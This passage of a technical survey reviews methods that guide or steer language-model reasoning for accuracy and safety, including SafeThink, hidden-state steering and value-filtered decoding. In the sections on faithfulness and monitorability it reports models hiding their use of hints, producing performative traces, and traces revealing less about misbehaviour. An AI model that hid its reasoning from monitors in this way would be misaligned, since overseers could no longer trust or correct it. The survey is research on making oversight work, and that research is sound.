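| Mazes | 88.5% | 97.7% | 133% | 88.6% |
| Spatial relations on a map | 74.7% | 84.7% | 153% | 74.9% |
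| Making 24 from four numbers | 95.0% | 97.2% | 62% | 97.4% |
| Large logic puzzles | 79.2% | 92.2% | 103% | 96.8% |
| Code in the language Lean | 56.1% | 71.6% | 134% | 56.6% |

On mazes, maps and code, three extra responses barely helped without a reliable judge. On the logic puzzles, best-of-4 did better than interwhen but used almost four times as many tokens. The number game needed fewer tokens than usual because the system stops the trace as soon as the program confirms a solution.

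Checking during the trace also beat checking at the end with the same programs. With up to four attempts, a final check left maze accuracy at 88.8%, compared with 97.9% for checks along the way. The final check used almost no extra tokens, so it must have rejected very few answers. The final answer to a maze question is a letter from A to D, which gives a program little to check. Part of the maze gain may come from one of the feedback messages, which includes the benchmark's definition of direction in addition to pointing out an error.

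Most tasks don't come with rules written in code, so Bhat and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write checking programs from policy documents, such as the rulebook of a telecoms help desk in the benchmark τ²-bench. These programs raised the Qwen3 model's success rate from 32.2% to 42.1%. The rate rose to 71.1% after the researchers studied traces from ten training tasks and added missing rules. In one case, the policy allowed a refill of at most 2 GB of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. Adding a check that the agent had done everything the user asked for raised the success rate to 87.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from requirements that the written policy had left out or misstated.

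### Steps that are tool calls

An agent's tool call, such as a search or a file command, can be hard to score even though the step has a clear beginning and end. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collects 984 decisions from four benchmarks. Each decision comes with the history so far, a correct call and a plausible wrong one. In one case, a user wants some files copied to a backup folder. The wrong call passes full file paths to the copy command, which in this environment accepts only names in the current folder. The correct call changes the current folder first.

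Process reward models for mathematics or web browsing picked the right call 49% to 53% of the time, which is about chance level. GPT-5 reached 74.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 75.1%. A 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained for the purpose with reinforcement learning scored highest, at 78.6%.

The small model's lead depends on the two benchmarks that supplied its training data. On the other two, it averaged 79%, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 92% for Claude. Oddly, GPT-5 and Claude scored below 50% on BFCL, one of the training benchmarks, although both were among the three models used to vet its test cases. Either the task is very confusing or some of the labels are wrong.

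Using a poor scorer can be worse than using none. Li and colleagues used various models to choose among eight candidates on two of the benchmarks, and those that had scored below 50% on ToolPRMBench often reduced the agent's success rate. For a rule like the one about file paths, a short program would be more reliable than any of these scorers and use less compute.

### What guidance removes from a trace

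Wang and colleagues show three pairs of kept and rejected blocks. In one pair, the problem is about a lottery in which a player picks four numbers out of ten and wins a prize if at least two match. In the rejected block, the model omits the case of exactly three matches and counts 91 winning combinations. It then counts a second way and gets the correct answer, 115, but writes that something is wrong and settles on 186. The value model scored this block 0.009 and the kept one, which went straight to 115, 0.996.

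In another rejected block, which scored 0.395, the model looks for solutions by trial and error and stops at 10, one short of the next solution. A third rejected block scored 0.337 even though the model had misread the problem at the start, so the value model can miss a fatal error in a fluent trace. In all three pairs, the value model scored direct deduction higher than wandering reasoning.

Guided traces were also shorter, averaging 11,219 tokens compared with 12,793. Up to half of the base model's responses hit the token limit, and the value model had learned to count those as failures, so much of the reduction may come from avoiding endless loops. The system still generates and discards many blocks.

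Shorter traces could mean that guidance removes useful detours. The long blocks offer some protection against this, since a mistake and its correction often fit in the same 4,096-token block, so the value model scores them together. This might also explain why small blocks did worse. interwhen keeps the trace up to the check and prompts a correction, but it could interrupt a model that was only testing a hypothesis. Neither paper reports how often rejected passages would have led to the right answer, which the researchers could measure by letting the base model continue some of them.

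Losing some self-correction may not matter much. Reasoning models correct themselves more than other models do, but *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that self-correction is not among the behaviours most associated with correct answers. *Know When to Stop* (2026) divides traces at the points where the model states an intermediate answer, and shows that further reflection sometimes improves the answer and sometimes spoils it. Bhat and colleagues also tried ending the trace as soon as the model had stated the same answer twice in a row. This saved 32% of the tokens on mazes with no loss of accuracy, but on Lean code it reduced accuracy from 56.1% to 52.9%, so the extra reasoning was useful there.

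### Stronger base models

Wang and colleagues used the same small value model to guide larger DeepSeek models. With the 7-billion-parameter model, search beat the majority vote by 5.9 points, about the same as with the 1.5-billion model. With the 14-billion model, the lead shrank to 1.4 points, and on AIME 2025 search scored 59.6%, below the majority vote's 67.0%. The budget also fell from 256 responses to 128 and then 64 as the models grew, which may account for some of the decline. They suspect that the larger model's traces are too unlike the value model's training data, and recommend training a new value model on completions from a similarly capable model. All three base models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

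More recently, interwhen used program checks to raise GPT-5.4's score on VitaBench, a set of travel-booking tasks, but only from 55.0% to 57.7%. A stronger model makes fewer reasoning errors for a verifier to catch. The checks for the telecoms tasks also contained rules missing from the policy, which even a stronger model couldn't follow without being told them. On those tasks, interwhen raised the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 71.5% to 94.7%.

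## Guiding reasoning steps towards safe answers

If a model works out in its trace how to hide the double dose, it has already put the method in writing, even if it then declines to answer. In mathematics, by contrast, a mistake in the trace does no harm if the model corrects it before the final answer. Some systems show the trace to users, store it in logs or pass it to other programs. Scoring the trace for safety can therefore aim to keep harmful content out of the trace, and to make a safe final answer more likely. The second aim is achievable only if the trace affects the answer.

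### Does the trace decide the answer?

Suppose a base model refuses a certain request half the time. If half of its reasoning traces always lead to a refusal and the other half never do, a value model can determine whether the base model refuses by choosing the trace. If every trace leads to a refusal half the time, all traces have the same value, and choosing among them doesn't change the refusal rate.

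Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested which case is closer to the truth. They gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. A grader scored how far each answer complied, from 0 to 1. In the first case above, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0.5 across all answers to a prompt but 0 among answers that share a trace. In the second case, both would be 0.5. For all four models, fixing the trace made the scores vary much less. With GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation fell to 0.003, although this model refused most of the prompts whatever it wrote in the trace.

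Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked at prompts where the outcome depended on the trace. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model complete each prefix ten times, in effect estimating the prefix's value by sampling. For a small Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. For GPT-OSS-20B, it became settled gradually over the trace. The two models differ in both size and training, so the cause of this difference is unclear.

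The wording of the first sentence could matter more than its meaning. One opening, which noted that someone was asking about identity theft, led the distilled model to refuse in all 15 attempts. Another with nearly the same meaning led it to comply almost every time. A scorer that judges only a step's content would probably rate the two alike, but a value model trained on how this base model's responses end could learn to tell them apart.

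### A phrase inserted early

If the first few sentences have so much influence, correcting them should make answers much safer. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this by applying their method, SafeThink, to six open models that, like SafeWork-R1, reason over text and images. Training such models to reason can make them much less safe. On Hades, a set of harmful requests with images, attacks succeeded 19% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69% against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built on it.

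SafeThink works as follows:

1. The base model writes the next step of its trace.
2. A safety model, Llama Guard 3, scores the trace so far on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is at least 0, the system keeps the step.
4. If the score is lower, the system discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the base model try again, with three candidates.

Llama Guard judges only the text so far, so it is a verifier and not a value model.

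To find the phrase, the researchers had GPT-4 read unsafe traces and suggest short corrections. They then looked for a correction that raised the safety score a lot while keeping the KL divergence low. A phrase that only prompted a pause, "Wait, think again", did not raise the score above the threshold.

Selecting the safest candidate was not enough without the phrase. On Hades, Ghosal and colleagues had three of the models write up to 20 candidates for the next step, but even the safest scored below the threshold. With the phrase, two candidates were enough. The models could still write safe steps after these prompts, but almost never did until the phrase made such steps likely again.

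The researchers also limited SafeThink to the first few steps of the trace. In the three combinations of model and benchmark they tried, the attack success rate fell steeply within three steps, often within two, and later interventions added little.

The table compares SafeThink with three simpler defences. MathVista is a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures.

| Defence | What it does to the trace | Successful attacks | MathVista accuracy |
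|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| ZeroThink | Leaves it empty | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| LessThink | Keeps it very short | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| ZS-SafePath | Always opens it with a phrase about safety | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | Corrects steps that score too low | 5.3% | 63.5% |

The gains were similar across the four benchmarks. For example, attack success rates fell from 63% to 6% for LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K, from 69% to 6% for R1-Onevision on Hades, from 49% to 4% for OpenVLThinker on FigStep and from 60% to 3% for Vision-R1 on MM-SafetyBench. Replacing Llama Guard with another safety model, Qwen3Guard, gave similar results on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it. SafeThink added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to responses that took about 7 to 9 seconds.

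An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in the trace or the answer of any of three responses. Because this strict measure covers answers as well as traces, at most about 5% of attacks can have produced a harmful answer, even though SafeThink intervenes only in the trace. For these models, a corrected trace was almost always followed by a safe answer. However, the inserted phrase stays in the text, so it may influence the answer as much as the reasoning after it does.

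MathVista is a weak test of side effects because its questions rarely look dangerous enough to trigger the monitor. It can't show how often SafeThink would interfere with a legitimate question about warfarin. Even on mathematics, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 reduced R1-Onevision's accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4%, with little gain in safety. The researchers also chose the phrase using prompts from the same four benchmarks, so new kinds of attack might be harder to stop. A model like GPT-OSS-20B, which settles on a refusal gradually, might need checks well beyond the third step.

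A monitor can also stop the model, like the one in *Beyond Content Safety*, which runs alongside the base model, reads each reasoning step and halts generation when it finds a problem. On the warfarin question, halting would also prevent the woman from getting the warning about ibuprofen.

### When trace and answer disagree

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often the trace and the answer differ in safety. They tested 15 reasoning models on 41,000 prompts each. Two language models scored every trace and answer on twenty principles, such as privacy and physical harm, using a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is a severe violation. A trace or answer counted as unsafe if its two scores averaged at least 4 on any principle. The table shows six of the models, including those with the highest and lowest rates in each column.

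| Model | Unsafe trace, safe answer | Safe trace, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Gemini-Flash-3 | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

Traces were on average less safe than answers for all 15 models, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but the largest gap in average severity was 0.028 points on the five-point scale. For six of the models, the more common mismatch was a safe trace followed by an unsafe answer. In one case, a user asked for recipes that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2. The trace discussed the setting and how to sort the recipes, but the answer gave instructions for making weapons. A system that scored only the trace would not have detected those instructions.

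*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) found that the trace and the answer differed in safety much more often than Li and colleagues reported, in 0% to 26% of responses across five open models and two sets of harmful requests. The two studies are hard to compare because Li and colleagues counted only severe violations, and many of their prompts produced little harm in either the trace or the answer. GPT-OSS-20B was among the most consistent models in both studies.

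Zhou and colleagues blame training that rewards only the final answer. As evidence, they show that a model's activations separate harmful from harmless prompts better at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning trace. But the model has read its own trace by the time it starts the answer, which could explain the difference. The distilled Llama model had one of the highest rates of disagreement, yet according to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek trained it by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so it could at most have inherited the problem from its teacher model.

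Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found one way a cautious trace can end in a harmful answer. They trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's internal activations. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high for most of the trace, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Since the distilled Llama model's first sentence often determined the outcome, the probe was probably detecting that the request was harmful rather than that the model would refuse.

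A verifier could approve every line of a cautious reasoning trace up to the last, which gives an unsafe answer. A value model trained on finished responses from the same base model should score the trace lower, because its training data would include many traces like this.

### Steering hidden states instead

Li and colleagues also tried to make both parts safer. Their method changes the base model's hidden states once, after the model has read the prompt and before it starts the trace. The method uses no external value model and compares no candidates.

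For each of the twenty principles, the researchers averaged the hidden states from examples judged safe and from examples judged unsafe. The direction from the unsafe average to the safe one is v. For a new prompt with hidden state h, the system computes

new hidden state = h + α · (sum of v over the active principles)

A principle is active if h is closer to its unsafe average than to its safe average by at least a set margin. This rule is a kind of gate, but unlike SafeWork-R1's, it switches directions on and off inside the base model. The number α sets the strength, and 2.0 worked best.

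The table gives the number of unsafe traces and answers before and after steering, on 2,000 held-out prompts and 2,000 prompts from other sources.

| Model | Prompts | Unsafe traces | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Held-out | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Other sources | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Held-out | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
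| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Other sources | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Held-out | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Other sources | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

Every count fell, but unsafe answers didn't always fall as much as unsafe traces. On the held-out prompts, MiMo's unsafe traces fell by 77% and its unsafe answers by only 24%. It gave 161 unsafe answers and 54 unsafe traces, so at least 107 of those answers followed a trace that the judges considered safe. For the smallest DeepSeek model on prompts from other sources, the minimum number of such answers rose from 89 to 184. Steering thus made the trace a worse guide to the answer in these two cases. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved about equally on traces and answers.

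When the researchers removed the gate and applied all twenty directions to every prompt, the drop in the unsafe rate shrank from 45 percentage points to 5 for the smallest model, and from 40 to 25 for the 7-billion DeepSeek model. With the gate, the DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three general tests, while the other two models lost more. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so an operator can't use it through an ordinary commercial interface.

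### Reasoning about human values

Safety at least has clear violations. Human values often conflict, so one might expect a model to need some reasoning before it can act on them. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning helps, using 4,941 dilemmas in which someone asks for advice. The model first stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security and achievement. It then gave advice either directly ("fast") or after writing out four reasoning steps ("slow"). A judge model labelled the values expressed in the advice. With +1 for encourage, 0 for neutral and −1 for discourage, the distance between the stated and expressed values is

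distance = (1/20) · Σ |stated − expressed|, summed over the ten values

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if all ten values are reversed. GPT-4o's distance was 0.1685 with fast thinking and 0.1785 with slow thinking. This difference of 0.01 is small, equivalent to one value being off by one extra notch, for example neutral instead of encouraged, in about one in five responses.

On a subset of 500 dilemmas, slow thinking also lowered a second measure, the alignment rate, by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It raised the rate by 0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o is a 2024 model that didn't learn to write long reasoning traces, and its slow thinking consisted of four steps that the prompt asked for. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about current reasoning models, but it shows that asking for reasoning doesn't reliably bring advice closer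 to stated values.

Rakshit and colleagues then built a system that compares the values a text expresses with the stated values and rewrites the text to reduce the difference. Rewriting GPT-4o's reasoning and generating new advice from it hardly changed the alignment rate (0.432 before, 0.431 to 0.444 after). Rewriting fast advice directly raised the rate from 0.451 to between 0.539 and 0.577.

This comparison is biased towards rewriting the advice, because the system chose its rewrites with the same method the researchers used to grade them. People who compared the responses without knowing which was which saw a smaller difference. Excluding ties, they preferred responses with rewritten reasoning over their baseline 57% to 60% of the time, and responses with rewritten advice over theirs 65% to 68% of the time. With only 60 dilemmas per comparison, the true difference could be close to zero.

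The reasoning also often mentioned values, such as power and achievement, that did not appear in the advice. Rakshit and colleagues treat this as suppression, but sometimes the model may simply have considered a value and decided against it.

### What the trace can leave out

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a trace as faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. One test is to change a step that ought to matter and check whether the answer changes. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), information can pass from the prompt to the answer either through the trace or directly. In a typical test, researchers add a misleading hint to the prompt. The model changes its answer to match, but the trace stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

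The direct route from prompt to answer limits what guidance can do. If the wording of the warfarin prompt makes the base model explain the hidden dose whatever its trace contains, a value model could choose among a hundred traces without making the answer any safer. An accurate value model would give them all the same low value, which the system could at least treat as a warning.

Several studies suggest that the direct route is common. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites tests from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently used a hint without mentioning it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open models often settled on an answer internally well before it appeared in the trace, then kept writing what looked like reasoning. Reasoning models may do better, though. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that found them substantially more faithful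 than other models, but that work used only one type of hint.

Traces also tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to do the task, as it might on a hard mathematics problem. Refusing an obviously harmful request takes very little reasoning, so traces are probably less faithful in safety cases. The results of Yamaguchi and colleagues are consistent with this. They show that the text of the trace influences refusals, but two openings with the same meaning led to opposite outcomes, which suggests that the influence doesn't always come from the stated reasons.

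The problem is likely to grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models which predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and concludes that traces will become harder to use for monitoring as models improve. In OpenAI's tests, the traces of its Astra model already contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*. Still, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading traces reveals more than watching a model's actions alone, and that longer traces usually reveal more. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that pressure on visible reasoning can make it less informative, but this warning concerns training, which changes how the model reasons, not selecting candidates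 from an unchanged model.

### Which part to score

If users, logs or other programs receive the trace, a system should score the trace and the answer separately. Suppose the trace on the warfarin question lists foods that mask a crushed tablet, and the answer then declines to help. A value model that predicts only the safety of the answer could correctly give this trace a high score, so the system needs another score for harmful content in the trace.

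Recent training methods already distinguish safe reasoning from safe answers. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) gives reasoning tokens and answer tokens different rewards, and penalises a harmful trace even if the answer is safe. Zhou and colleagues also reward both safe reasoning and safe answers. Developers could use the same labels to train two value models for guidance. Another precedent is *AURA* (2025), whose process reward model gives reasoning steps separate scores for different kinds of error.

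If nobody sees the reasoning trace, it matters only for its effect on the answer. The best scorer is then a value model trained on the safety of the final answer, because it doesn't penalise a trace for discussing harm. To refuse to help with the hidden dose, the base model may first have to write that giving someone sedatives without their knowledge is dangerous. A scorer that rejected every mention of the subject could remove the step that leads to the refusal. The answer still needs its own check, since an unsafe answer can follow a safe trace.

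Scoring only the reasoning trace is hard to justify, because the answer is usually much shorter and checking it as well adds little work. SafeThink comes closest to making trace-only scoring work, with models whose early steps seem to determine the rest.

To guide a model towards human values, developers should probably start by steering its answers rather than its reasoning steps. When the researchers repaired GPT-4o's reasoning, its advice barely moved towards its stated values, and a value model that selects reasoning steps would have the same problem. A model trained to use its reasoning trace might respond better, and the same experiment could test this.

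## Deciding when to intervene in a response

A system also has to decide how often to act on its scores, whichever part of a response it scores. Most responses need no help. Einbinder and colleagues tested an unguided base model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which include many risky requests, and it still gave a harmless response 84% of the time. Changing one of those responses is an unnecessary intervention.

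### Why good answers get worse

Exponential reweighting changes the odds at every token, even where every likely token would lead to a safe response. Suppose two possible next words in the warning about ibuprofen both have a true value of 0.95, but the value model predicts 0.90 for one and 1.00 for the other. At a strength of 2, this error raises the odds of the second word over the first by a factor of 1.22. If such shifts change 2% of tokens, a 200-token response has less than a 2% chance of matching what the base model would have written. Controlled Decoding, ARGS and CARDS changed every response in experiments by Einbinder and colleagues.

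A value model for safety predicts only safety, so an intervention can make a response less accurate, less useful or worse in style without lowering its score. Refusals also get nearly perfect safety scores, which makes the system more likely to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). A score that covers more than safety can reduce over-refusal. In Lin and Zhang's comparison of decoding rules, every rule reduced refusals of harmless questions, presumably because their reward model gave unhelpful refusals low scores.

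### Forbidding only the worst tokens

Value-filtered decoding, the method of Einbinder and colleagues, forbids every token with a value below a cut-off c and otherwise keeps the base model's distribution:

q(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) / Z if V(prefix + token) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. The table applies a cut-off of 0.5 to the three-token example.

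| Token | Base probability | Value | Reweighted, strength 2 | Filtered, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.4 |

B stays more likely than C, although C has the higher value, because the filter leaves the choice among acceptable tokens to the base model. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the filter makes the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that rules out every token below the cut-off c. The change at a single token can still be large, and here the KL divergence is 0.69, compared with 0.16 for reweighting. The filter's advantage is that it changes nothing where every token is above the cut-off.

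The system draws one token from the base model and checks its value. If the value is too low, it draws 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value.

### A limit on unnecessary interventions

With exact values, the share of safe responses that the filter changes is at most

c / (1 − c) · mean of (1 − p) / p

where p is the base model's chance of a safe response to a given prompt, and the mean is over safe responses. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, the limit is about 11% at c = 0.5 and 3% at c = 0.2.

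The proof follows the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V) / V, as the response grows. Among responses that end safely, these odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, so on average they neither rise nor fall from one token to the next. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a one in nine chance of ever reaching nine times the starting money. With p = 0.9, the odds start at 1/9, and the value falls below 0.5 only if they rise above 1, which requires a ninefold increase. The chance of this happening in a response that ends safely is therefore at most 1/9, or about 11%.

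The mean in the formula also equals the base model's overall rate of unsafe responses divided by its rate of safe ones. If 84% of the model's responses are safe, this ratio is 0.19, so the limit is 19% at c = 0.5 and about 5% at c = 0.2.

How close the limit is to the true figure depends on c. In the warfarin example, 60% of responses continue with "the easiest way is", and only one in ten of those ends safely. The other 40% all end safely. A filter with c just above 0.1 blocks the first continuation, which changes 6 of every 46 safe responses, or 13%, and the formula also gives 13%. At c = 0.5 the filter still changes 13%, but the formula gives 117%, which is useless as a limit because the share can't exceed 100%.

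The fair-game argument works only if each value is the true average of the values that can follow it. A trained value model doesn't guarantee this, so Einbinder and colleagues choose c from data:

1. The base model responds to 1,000 held-out prompts, and a judge picks out the safe responses (about 860 on the Anthropic data).
2. For each safe response, the system records the lowest value that the value model predicts at any token.
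3. The developer sets a target α, the share of safe responses that the filter may change.
4. The system picks the highest c that meets the target. With α = 5% and 860 safe responses, c is the 43rd lowest of the recorded minimums.

This guarantee holds however bad the value model is, though a bad one forces a lower c and so gives less protection. It requires new prompts to resemble the held-out ones, and it covers only the average across all prompts. If medical questions made up 5% of the traffic, a filter could change 60% of the safe answers to them and 2% of all other safe answers, and still meet a 5% target.

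### What the filter achieved

The table shows results on the Anthropic data. The share of unchanged responses includes unsafe ones.

| Target α | Responses unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 100% | 84% | – |
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45% |
| 65% | 31% | 96% | 43% |
| 85% | 13% | 96% | 42% |

At the gentlest setting, the filter did not improve safety, even though it must have changed most of the unsafe responses. It changed 17% of all responses, and safe ones can account for only about 4 of those 17 percentage points. Most of the unsafe responses it changed seem to have stayed unsafe. A low cut-off explains this, because a filter that forbids tokens with values below 0.2 still allows a token with a value of 0.25, which leads to an unsafe ending three times out of four.

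Safety improved meaningfully only at settings where the filter also changed a large share of good responses. The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful. A better test is to compare only the safe outputs. On those, the other methods became less helpful and less similar to the base model, while the filter showed no significant decline.

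An unnecessary intervention can make a safe response unsafe. In one case, a user asked about Molotov cocktails. The base model declined and suggested reading about the history of the name, but the filtered response went on to describe the device.

At α = 45%, the filter scored 93.5% and Controlled Decoding scored 90.5%. The gap is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter led by 93.5% to 79.5%, but this was at a target of 85%, and it left only 12% of responses unchanged. The same Llama model labelled the training data and judged the results.

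Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the values. Even when the noise was twice as large as the normal variation in the values, the filter kept 94.5% of responses harmless on the Anthropic data, compared with 89% for Controlled Decoding. Across three datasets and five noise levels, the filter did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. The test measured only harmlessness, not how many good responses the noisy filter changed.

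An error in a token's estimated value affects the filter only if it moves the token across the cut-off. In the three-token example, errors smaller than 0.1 change nothing. A slightly larger error can push B below 0.5, which gives C all the probability and shifts 60% of the distribution. By comparison, exponential reweighting at a strength of 2 can shift at most 15% with errors of 0.15. The filter is therefore robust only when few tokens have values near the cut-off.

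### Steering where the base model is unsure

Another way to intervene less is to skip most tokens. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies exponential reweighting only where the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution is above a threshold, and samples from the base model elsewhere. The rationale is that the points where several continuations are plausible determine the direction of a response, and most other tokens follow from those choices.

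Choosing which tokens to steer by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, worked better than steering random tokens, the first tokens of the response, or tokens picked out by the model's attention patterns. Steering the first tokens was competitive only on harmful requests and only when the system steered few tokens, which fits the finding that a reasoning model's first few steps can determine whether it refuses. On ordinary requests, the uncertain tokens were spread through the whole response.

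Nearly every model did best with 20% to 80% of its tokens steered. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings, from 1 to 10, on 100 prompts of each kind. The unguided and steered models had only been pretrained, while the developers of Qwen3 and Llama had trained the official versions to follow instructions.

| Model | Prompts | Unguided | Every token steered | Uncertain tokens steered | Official version |
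|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmful | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

Steering only the uncertain tokens, rather than every token, made little difference on harmful requests but helped on ordinary ones. With Qwen3-4B, it raised the rating on ordinary requests by half a point, while steering every token left the rating unchanged. This is consistent with much of the guidance on ordinary requests being unnecessary.

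Results against the official versions are more mixed. Hu and colleagues report that Qwen3 models with 20% to 40% of tokens steered matched or beat their official counterparts on most benchmarks, while Llama models did so only on safety. But GPT-4o rated the steered Llama model far below the official one even on harmful requests. Poor writing may partly explain this, since the rating covers overall quality and Llama's pretrained models often repeated the question or drifted off topic. The pretrained Qwen3 models already wrote orderly answers, so there was less for guidance to fix. The experiments also capped responses at 256 tokens, so they provide little evidence about long reasoning traces.

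The best entropy threshold was about 1.0 for most models and tasks. This is high, because a choice between two tokens has an entropy of at most 0.69. The 60/40 choice after "As for the tablets," has an entropy of 0.67, so if only two next tokens were possible there, the system would not steer the most important choice in the response. A real model would usually spread its probability over several wordings, which raises the entropy. Still, the system does not steer when the base model is confident about a harmful continuation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may matter a lot.

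They also trained their value model so that only its average prediction over the response had to match the final reward, whereas the usual training pushes the prediction at every prefix towards that reward. The predictions then varied more from token to token. When every token was steered, the reward of Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary requests was 5.5, compared with 3.1 under the usual training. But these predictions are no longer forecasts of the final reward, so a filter with a fixed cut-off could not use them in the same way.

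### Steering where the guide is confident

The guide's predictions can be uncertain too. In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a guide with 4 million parameters, a classifier that uses the base model's internal state to accept or reject a proposed token. An earlier method, MARA, applies this classifier to every token. On both general and safety prompts, the classifier's entropy stayed close to the maximum for two options, so at most tokens it gave "accept" and "reject" nearly equal probability.

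Their method, TUSA, gives each proposed token a score:

score = (ln 2 − entropy of the guide's output) · rarity of the token

The first factor is zero when the guide is split 50/50 and 0.37 when it is split 90/10. The second is the token's rarity, which runs from 0 for the most common tokens to 1 for the rarest, based on how many documents in a large collection contain the token. With a 90/10 split, "of" would score close to 0, and a word with a rarity of 0.8 would score 0.29.

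The system consults the guide only if the score reaches a set multiple of its average over the last ten tokens. If the guide rejects the token, the system tries the base model's next most likely one.

TUSA steers about half of all tokens (27% to 67%, depending on the model and the prompts) because its threshold follows the recent average. It therefore judges the guide's certainty relative to that average, and steers tokens that score above it even in a passage where the guide never gets beyond a 55/45 split.

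Rarity seems to matter more than confidence. In one test, using confidence alone improved on MARA by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the threshold, and adding rarity raised the gain to between 4.5 and 11 points. Choosing tokens this way also beat steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens, by 6 to 12 points on average across three safety benchmarks.

The headline result is a gain of up to 15.6 points over MARA in "safety preference", the share of wins minus the share of losses on a set of safety prompts. A response wins only if it is both more helpful and less harmful. In the comparison that produced the 15.6-point gain, helpfulness improved by 36.2 points and harmlessness fell by 5.5. Harmlessness fell in eight of the nine comparisons with Mistral models but rose in five of the six with Llama models. So for Mistral, guiding fewer tokens mostly made responses more helpful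 but somewhat less safe. Zhu and colleagues also tuned the settings separately for each model and benchmark, which an operator with mixed traffic couldn't easily do.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Sparse Junction Steering intervenes when the base model's entropy is high, which shows that the response could still go several ways. TUSA uses the guide's entropy instead and intervenes when it is low, because the guide's confidence shows whether its advice is worth following.

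| Base model | Guide | Sparse Junction Steering | TUSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Confident | Steers | Steers, unless the word is common |
| Unsure | Unsure | Steers | Usually leaves the token alone |
| Confident | Confident | Leaves the token alone | Steers, unless the word is common |
| Confident | Unsure | Leaves the token alone | Usually leaves the token alone |

In the third row, TUSA could catch a base model that is about to write something harmful with full confidence. Sparse Junction Steering risks acting on noise in the second row. A system that required both conditions would intervene less often, but it would not intervene in the third-row case.

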